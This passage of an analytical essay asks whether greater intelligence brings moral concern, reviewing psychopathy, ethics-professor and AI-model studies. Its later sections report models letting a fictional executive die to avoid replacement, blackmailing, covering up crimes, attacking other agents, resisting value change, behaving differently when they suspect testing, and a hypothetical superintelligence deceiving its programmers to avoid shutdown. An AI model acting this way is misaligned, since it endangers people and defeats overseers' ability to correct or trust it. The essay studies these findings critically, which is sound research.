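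All this is reasonable evidence that a mind good at modelling people will probably be good at working out what hurts them and what they consider fair. It is weaker evidence that such a mind would be moved by what it knows. Railton says an artificial system wouldn't need human feelings to be ethical, but it would need to model other people's goals and give those goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. A machine that learns by predicting people will get better at modelling their goals, because accurate predictions depend on it. But it can predict people well without giving their goals any weight, just as a confidence trickster can work out what his victim wants without caring about it.

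Railton knows that selfish people can be clever, but he replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is easier than building one. For instance, self-driving cars that pool their data will learn to drive safely in more situations than cars that don't. He expects superintelligent machines to see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if the machines have grown up among us. But this gives a machine a reason to cooperate with people only while they have something to offer it, and AlphaGo+++ could pool its knowledge with copies of itself instead.

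Greene (2017), replying to Railton's optimism about moral intuition, argues that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions. Railton himself reports that as infants become more socially skilled, they increasingly favour people they see as members of their own group. A machine that learned from us could pick up the same habit, and might not count us as members of its group.

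### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulation, a lack of guilt and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Railton cites research in which psychopaths have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves, unlike the brilliant, controlled psychopaths often seen in films. He takes this as a sign that a mind can't lose its moral sensitivity without losing other abilities.

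Early studies seemed to show that psychopaths lack moral knowledge as well. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) describes the test they used. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. In a small study by the psychologist James Blair, psychopaths didn't reliably make this distinction. They tended to say that both kinds of act were wrong, regardless of who allowed them. Perhaps they couldn't see how hair-pulling differs from talking in class because they don't feel for the victim. Or they may have been prisoners trying to sound virtuous.

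*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) tested 109 imprisoned offenders with a version of the test that made them choose between the two categories, so that condemning everything no longer helped. Total psychopathy score didn't predict how well an offender did, but some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. The IQ result gives Railton some support, since it links general intelligence to recognising moral wrongs, though not to avoiding them.

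*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) is the best-known study on the other side. The researchers gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. All three groups were more willing to cause a death by flipping a switch than by pushing someone, and their overall answers did not differ detectably (P = 0.81). In a separate questionnaire, participants rated how important it is to keep promises, not to steal and so on. The psychopaths averaged 276, the healthy men 286 and the other offenders 290, and these differences were also not significant.

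The title claims more than the experiment can support. Participants answered "Would you do it?", which is a different question from whether it would be right. The study was also small, with 14 psychopaths and 35 healthy men. A difference between the groups would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations, a very large effect in psychology, for a study of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

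*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) is a meta-analysis of the available studies. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size, a gap that Cima and her colleagues would probably have missed. So psychopaths' moral judgement does seem to differ from other people's, but far less than their behaviour would suggest.

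Some of the differences between psychopaths and others concern the victims. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic prisoners with 25 others and found that the psychopaths judged accidental harm more leniently, perhaps because the victim's suffering made less impression on them. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders about their moral priorities. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but didn't differ from the rest on respect for authority, loyalty or purity.

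Other experiments try to separate knowledge from motivation. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study of 102 students, in which psychopathic traits predicted what people said they would *do* in a dilemma but not what they considered acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study in the United States that asked some participants for their own opinion of an act and others for society's opinion. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy partly misunderstand society's standards and partly hold different standards of their own. If they only misunderstood what society condemns, their answers should have been equally unusual in both conditions.

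This research counts against a tight link between moral knowledge and concern, because some people can pass most tests of moral knowledge and still be dangerous to others. It doesn't rule out a looser version of Railton's hypothesis, because the differences in judgement are small but real. It also can't show whether a psychopath who gives the normal answer understands it as other people do.

### Intelligence and antisocial behaviour

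Clever people are slightly less psychopathic and less violent, as we would expect if intelligence made people good. In a meta-analysis, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018) found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. The correlations were a little stronger for two diagnoses that depend more directly on behaviour, at −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder and −0.11 for conduct disorder, its counterpart in children and adolescents.

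More intelligent people tend to score lower on the emotional part of psychopathy, such as callousness, but higher on the interpersonal part, which includes superficial charm and manipulation. That is roughly what one would expect if intelligence helps people get what they want from others.

A correlation of −0.13 is also too weak to support much extrapolation. Even if it were entirely causal and stayed linear well beyond the human range, a mind ten standard deviations more intelligent than the average person would be 1.3 standard deviations less antisocial, as about one person in ten already is.

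The link between intelligence and violence is probably not entirely causal. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, studied 700,514 Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test when called up for military service. For each additional standard deviation of intelligence, a man's underlying tendency to be convicted of a violent crime was 0.19 standard deviations lower. Adjusting for childhood income and similar factors hardly changed this, but when the researchers compared full brothers, the figure fell to 0.10. Measurement error explains part of the drop, and the rest presumably reflects what brothers share, such as parents and neighbourhood.

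The remaining link between intelligence and crime isn't necessarily due to morality either. Clever offenders may be better at not getting caught, and people who do well at school usually have more to lose by going to prison. A man with a good job might avoid violence to keep it, even if he cared nothing for the people he would hurt. We therefore can't tell from crime figures whether intelligent people know more about right and wrong, care more about it, or are just more careful. AlphaGo+++ could also be careful, and spare people as long as killing them would make it lose games.

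### Professional ethicists

Ethics professors have spent years reasoning about right and wrong, and they know the arguments better than almost anyone. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) examined whether they also behave better. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects in the United States about behaviour such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. For some of these behaviours, they also checked the answers against records or ran their own tests. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any issue.

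The most striking result was that the groups differed much more in their views on eating meat than in whether they ate it. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the other professors. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors.

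*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors: A Replication-Extension in German-Speaking Countries* (Schönegger and Wagner, 2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors. The ethicists again behaved no better than the other professors on most issues. The exception was meat. Ethicists held stricter views about eating it and reported eating less. Their extra reflection may have led them to eat less meat, or people who already avoided meat may have been more likely to study ethics.

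Neither survey can separate those explanations, because nobody assigned the professors to their subjects at random. Ethics might even attract people who find it hard to be good and improve them until they are only average. The surveys also compare highly educated people who had all thought about morality to some extent, so they measure how much a great deal of additional reasoning adds, which seems to be very little. They provide almost no evidence about killing itself, since the professors in every group presumably disapproved of murder and didn't commit any. They are relevant to whether people act on their moral conclusions, especially inconvenient ones.

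### A class on eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a later experiment that had the opposite result. The researchers assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic in a small class. The researchers later obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

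Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity. Opinions changed too, with 43 per cent of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

This study is better evidence about the effects of moral reasoning than the surveys of ethicists, because assigning students to groups rules out most prior differences between them as an explanation, and the receipts don't depend on anyone's honesty. The class changed both students' opinions and what they bought for lunch, so the study is relevant to both moral knowledge and motivation. However, we can't tell which part of the class caused these changes. Students might have responded to the argument,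 the video, or seeing classmates take vegetarianism seriously.

A second study by the same team, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to find out. All 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by James Rachels, and half also watched a film with factory-farm footage. The film made no detectable difference to their opinions. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases, but it stayed constant in a comparison group of 226 students who hadn't taken the class. The drop may have been bigger for those who saw the film, but the numbers were small. This time, students weren't randomly assigned to the comparison group.

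Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020) found a similar effect in *Eating to save the planet*. They randomly assigned students to hear a 50-minute talk about how meat affects the climate and people's health. The talk made students 4.6 percentage points less likely to buy a meal with meat, and a later analysis found that the reduction lasted three years. Some students may have been thinking of their own health, so this result is less clearly about morality.

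These experiments contradict the view that moral argument never changes behaviour. But Rachels starts from a premise most students already accept, that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, and applies it to what they eat for lunch. A student who had never cared about any creature's pain could follow the argument equally well and still order a burger. The effect was also modest. Most of the meat purchases continued, even though going without a burger is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up one's only goal.

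### From people to machines

Moral reasoning apparently sometimes changes people's behaviour, to a limited extent, by drawing on concerns they already have. Our ancestors depended on one another for food and protection, so natural selection favoured brains that made them care about at least some of the people around them. The helpful toddlers Railton discusses inherited this tendency to care. He suggests building something similar into machines by giving them curiosity and a default willingness to trust and cooperate. His advice is sensible, but it implies that a machine might not have these traits unless somebody puts them there.

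Our concern for others also evolved among creatures of roughly equal strength. Our power over farm animals is the human case that most resembles a superintelligence's power over us. People are much more intelligent than pigs and know that pigs can suffer, and a fair number of people have concluded that eating them is wrong, but eating meat is still common. The comparison isn't exact, because pigs can't argue with us and some people do stop eating them. But it shows that a more intelligent species with only weak concern for less intelligent animals can go on killing them even when it knows they can suffer.

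Another difficulty for Müller and Cannon's inference is that people may not revise their final goals at all. A student who gives up beef probably hasn't changed what she ultimately wants. She wanted to enjoy her lunch and to avoid being cruel, and she has learned that the two conflict. Even a soldier who becomes a pacifist may have found a new way to pursue something he valued all along. If humans' final goals are basic drives, as Dung's example of breathing suggests, hunger strikers are only a partial counterexample, because the cause they refuse to eat for outweighs their hunger without removing it.

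Humans may have no final goals in the strict sense, only a shifting collection of wants, habits and loyalties. This would help Müller and Cannon, because the only generally intelligent creatures we know well would then be unlike the Go player. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will have a single fixed goal would have to explain why it should differ from us. But the same possibility would weaken their argument from human reflection, because even if people revise a loose collection of wants, a system with one fixed goal might not revise that goal.

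Dung also replies that intelligence and goals might be independent in machines even if they are connected in humans. A child's wants and her understanding of the world develop together, through the same relationships with other people, whereas in reinforcement learning developers choose the reward separately. If Railton is right about children, it matters a great deal how closely a machine's training resembles a childhood.

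## Experiments with AI systems: moral judgement, values and choices about human lives

Dung sees reinforcement learning as an analogue of the orthogonality thesis, with the reward as the final goal and skill at earning it as intelligence. He says developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, provided the reward isn't too rare for the system to learn from.

The weak step is the inference from the reward to the goal. Dung uses "goal" in a deliberately thin sense, in which saying that a system has a goal just describes a pattern in its behaviour. In that sense, the game-playing programs that move in circles do have the goal of collecting points. But as with the penalty on killing that never came into play during training, we may not be able to tell from the reward what a system will pursue after training.

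Dung is less confident about systems trained in other ways, and cites a claim that those which learn purely from labelled examples can't have goals. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a mixed case because they first learn to predict human writing, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make their answers more acceptable to people. Human writing is full of moral opinions, so these models differ greatly from a program that has only played Go. They can at least answer questions about killing, and researchers have asked them many such questions.

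### Whom a driverless car should hit

In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable accident. The experiment collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as whether the potential victims are people or pets, their number and age, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Researchers have since given language models similar dilemmas and compared the answers.

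Moral Machine studies estimate how much changing each factor in a dilemma alters the chance of being spared, averaged over the other factors. In the human data, being a person instead of a pet raises that chance by about 60 percentage points. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models. For the GPT-4 family, the figure was above 90 points, and those models favoured larger groups over smaller ones just as strongly. Two of the smallest models, versions of Llama 3.2, slightly favoured saving the pets.

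The study sums up each model's agreement with people as the distance between its nine effects and the human ones, where zero would be perfect agreement. Among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance for the smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates, and an update to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 doubled its distance from 0.8 to 1.6. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

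Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters. If S is the size and D the distance from human preferences, the results roughly follow

D ∝ S^−0.10.

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 per cent closer to human preferences, since 10^−0.10 is about 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounts for only half of the variation, and Takemoto had to use estimated sizes for models whose companies don't publish them. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to human preferences, particularly the smaller ones.

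This is fair evidence that more capable models get better at giving the answers people give, and it supports the expectation that a superintelligence would know how much humans value their lives. But a model that differs more from people isn't necessarily further from the moral truth, if there is one. The GPT-4 models lose marks for putting more weight on saving humans than people do. People also tend to favour sparing those of high social status, by about 30 percentage points, and those who are physically fit, by about 20. A model that gave no weight to status or fitness would differ more from people, but many ethicists would consider it an improvement.

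### From an average to "everything else being equal"

One of the nine effects, the preference for saving the larger group, comes close to a small version of the disputed claim that killing humans has negative value. A model with this preference chooses fewer deaths over more, averaged across the other features of the dilemma.

Averaging is weaker than holding those features equal in every case, though. Let p(1, r) be the probability that a model spares a group when it is the larger one, and p(0, r) the probability when it is the smaller, with r standing for everything else in the dilemma. The researchers estimate the average of p(1, r) − p(0, r) over all the values of r they use. The strict reading of the clause requires the difference to be positive for *each* value of r. Suppose that it is +0.6 in two-thirds of the dilemmas and −0.3 in the rest:

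⅔ × 0.6 + ⅓ × (−0.3) = 0.3

On average, the model seems to have a solid preference for saving more people, but in a third of the cases it prefers to save fewer. As Kagan warned, a factor may not make the same difference everywhere, and a published average can't rule out such variation.

Someone also dies in every option the dilemmas offer, so a model's choices show how it ranks deaths against one another but not what it would give up to prevent them.

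### Values inferred from paired choices

To measure how language models trade off different outcomes, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because some models always pick the same letter when they prefer neither option.

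They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability. If x is 1 unit better than y and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

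A utility function fitted the larger models' answers well. Their answers rarely formed a cycle, in which x is preferred to y, y to z and z to x, and for the largest models the chance of such a cycle was below 1 per cent. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another.

This convergence seems to fit the moral-reasoning reply, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it arose because the models learned from much the same text. Separating the two explanations would require training equally capable models on very different material and checking whether their values still became more alike. Some of the values are also hard to attribute to moral insight. The utilities of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christians for one atheist. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.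 When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

More capable models tended to give lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, although there were exceptions. But they also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed greatly. This resembles the goal preservation that decision theorists expect of a system with a fixed goal. It is only a pattern of answers, though, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

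The trades between lives come from a curve fitted to each group of people. If N is the number of lives, the utility is

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Suppose a is 1 for both Americans and Japanese, while b is 0 for Americans and 2.3 for Japanese. A hundred American lives then have a utility of about 4.6, and so do ten Japanese lives. The same curve implies that going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from 800 million to 8 billion. The curve may describe a model's answers very well over the numbers in the experiment, but it would be a poor guide to its answers about killing everyone.

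The paired questions only approximate a *ceteris paribus* test. Each option specifies one thing and leaves the model to imagine the rest, so the test is closer to "all other things being normal" than "all other things being equal". A strict test could offer a choice between "you win 100 games of Go and humanity survives" and "you win 100 games and humanity is dead". Researchers could then estimate the weight c by adding wins to the second option until the answers split evenly. If that took 50 extra wins, the model would be answering like a player with u = w − 50d.

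### Does a model have one set of values?

A utility function is useful for prediction only if it stays much the same across situations. Mazeika and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they varied the language, spelling, wording and option labels of their questions, or placed the questions within pages of unrelated programming material.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, objected that none of these changes gave the model a different task. They presented 50 outcomes to five models, either in a bare question or as a choice to make while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The rankings were broadly similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, and nuclear war stayed near one end in all of them. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Rankings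 within the human life category, which compared deaths averted and years of life gained in different parts of the world, were among the least stable.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings changed with the setting, which bears directly on how far people can rely on them. When writing a school essay, the model ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

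Trhlik and colleagues also found that the ratio between the utilities of two outcomes typically varied by a factor of 2.47 across settings. This figure should be read with caution because such ratios depend on where zero is. They set zero at "no change", so an outcome the model rates as barely better than no change has a tiny utility, and dividing by it gives a large, unstable number. If A has a utility of 2 and B moves from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio of A to B drops from 20 to 10, even though B's utility has barely changed. The problem is probably smaller for comparisons of human life with a million or a hundred million dollars. Those ratios typically varied by a factor of 1.89, which is still a large change for a setting that has nothing to do with the value of life.

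A similar result holds for judgements about money. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should want $10 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers departed from this pattern enough that the researchers concluded no single utility function can summarise them faithfully. The models were guessing what other people want, so their answers are weaker evidence about their own values, if they have any.

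The debate about AlphaGo+++ concerns an agent with one utility function. Current language models fit that description for coarse comparisons, such as peace versus nuclear war. For finer comparisons, a model seems to have several related rankings, and its task influences which one appears.

### Do the stated values move anything?

Mazeika and colleagues found some sign that models also use their utilities when they answer open-ended questions instead of choosing between A and B. When asked, for instance, which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These answers are still only stated preferences.

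In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences would make a model work harder. They first confirmed that seven newer models chose coherently between pairs of outcomes, as utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94 per cent of the others. Most of the outcomes involved saving the lives of people of a given religion or nationality, or of animals of a given species. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without being shown the sponsor's promise.

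| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a strong effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on), against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no sponsor at all | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Offering a highly ranked outcome didn't produce better work than offering nothing. The models had room to improve, since a plain request for more effort usually worked. Their work also got worse when the cause was harmful, so they weren't ignoring the sponsor.

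This is like someone who says she would much rather save a thousand lives than ten, then puts the same effort into both. That can be reasonable if she always tries hard, but these models evidently didn't. However, a model may treat an imaginary sponsor's promise as background detail, and may respond to a harmful cause because it was trained to avoid such things. The result shows a gap between ranking an outcome highly and working towards it, but the models might still act to save someone in immediate danger.

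### Letting an executive die

In the best-known experiment on conduct, *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm where an executive was planning to replace the model. In one version, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could let the executive die by cancelling the alert that would bring the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

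Lynch and his colleagues, who did this work with the AI company Anthropic, stressed that they had contrived the situation to leave few other options and didn't consider it likely. In related scenarios in which a model could blackmail the executive, some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. This shows that an AI system's stated moral judgement doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly. The nearest human parallel is the offenders who pass tests of moral knowledge.

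These results do not show that the models regard a human death as neutral. When a model cancels the alert, the executive dies and the plan to replace the model fails. A system with u = w − 50d, which gives death negative value, also kills when it has enough to gain. The researchers would need a version in which the death makes no difference to the model's future or its task to measure how the death itself affects the model's choice. If a model cancelled the alert as often in that version, its behaviour would be much stranger, and perhaps more frightening, because protecting its future or its task could not explain the choice.

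The model in this story acts against its employer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which an agent's loyalty to the company conflicts with the law and ethics. It reports that agents explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime, and describes this as a gap in their training. An agent that has learned to serve the company's goals can apparently treat a crime as a problem to manage, as AlphaGo+++ treats its opponent.

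How a situation is described can also greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two simulated agents were running out of energy, and each could share what it had or attack the other to take it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials under the ordinary instructions and in 16.7 per cent when the instructions presented the situation as a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials either way, and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared. The reported percentages for attacking and sharing are all multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials in each condition. Because of this, and because the victims were other programs, the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would harm a person. But it does make it hard to attribute a single, fixed propensity to attack to a model.

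### Changing the values and keeping the skill

If values were part of intelligence, substantially changing a capable system's values would damage its abilities. Developers can test this by training a finished model further.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to answer paired questions as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. On questions it hadn't seen before, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. A second training objective kept the model close to its original state on ordinary text, and the researchers observed that this preserved its general performance. The share of free answers in which the model named its highest-utility option fell only from 36.6 to 30 per cent. So training could noticeably change the model's stated values while leaving the way it used them much the same.

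Other researchers made a model's values worse unintentionally. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave models further training on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice. In a control condition, models trained on equally flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class didn't develop this wider problem. The writer's implied intentions seem to have mattered more than the code.

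*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later findings that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports had similar effects in models from three families. The altered models can still refuse a direct request for something harmful while expressing much worse views in open conversation. A user who checked only whether a model refuses to help with violence could therefore miss the change.

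These results support the orthogonality thesis up to a point. Models that can still hold a conversation and write code can express quite different attitudes to human beings, and moderate changes in training are enough to switch between them. But the results also show that a model's values don't vary independently, because training it on bad code or bad advice also changes its views on human freedom. This might help Railton, since it suggests that moral traits come in bundles. However, the experiments only link bad values to each other, and he still has to show that good values are linked to general ability.

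In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the spread as broad but also uneven across questions. They found that a model's internal state on reading a question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards. This suggests that the training partly brings out tendencies the model already had.

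### What carries over to a superintelligence

Those tendencies presumably come from human writing, which contains both condemnations of mass murder and many stories about machines that enslave us. A language model's statement that killing everyone would be terrible may repeat the most common human opinion. The experiments can't show that the model produced it by reasoning, or that a system trained only on games of Go would reach the same conclusion. Takemoto's trend has the same limit, because extending it far enough would make the model answer exactly as people do, including their preference for the rich and the fit.

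Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, often following written rules that forbid help with killing. That training affects the answers at every stage, from the driverless cars to the imaginary sponsor. When a model avoids harmful causes, that is some evidence that the training works. The moral-reasoning reply depends on intelligence producing the same behaviour by itself, and the model's behaviour is no evidence that it would.

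A model may also recognise that it is taking part in a test. In the blackmail experiments, one of Anthropic's models blackmailed much more often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it stated that it was an evaluation. GPT-4o attacked less when the instructions mentioned a game. These effects can distort the results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because the scenario seems to call for it.

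None of these models is a superintelligence, and a more capable system would be harder to test in this way. AlphaGo+++, with its u = w, would have a good reason to answer every question about human life as its programmers hoped, since they might otherwise switch it off. A system that cared about people would give the same answers, so we learn more from failures in these experiments than from successes. If a model writes that an act is unethical and then does it, we know that its ability to make the judgement was not enough to stop it. But a model that saves the executive may have done so for reasons that would not apply outside the test.
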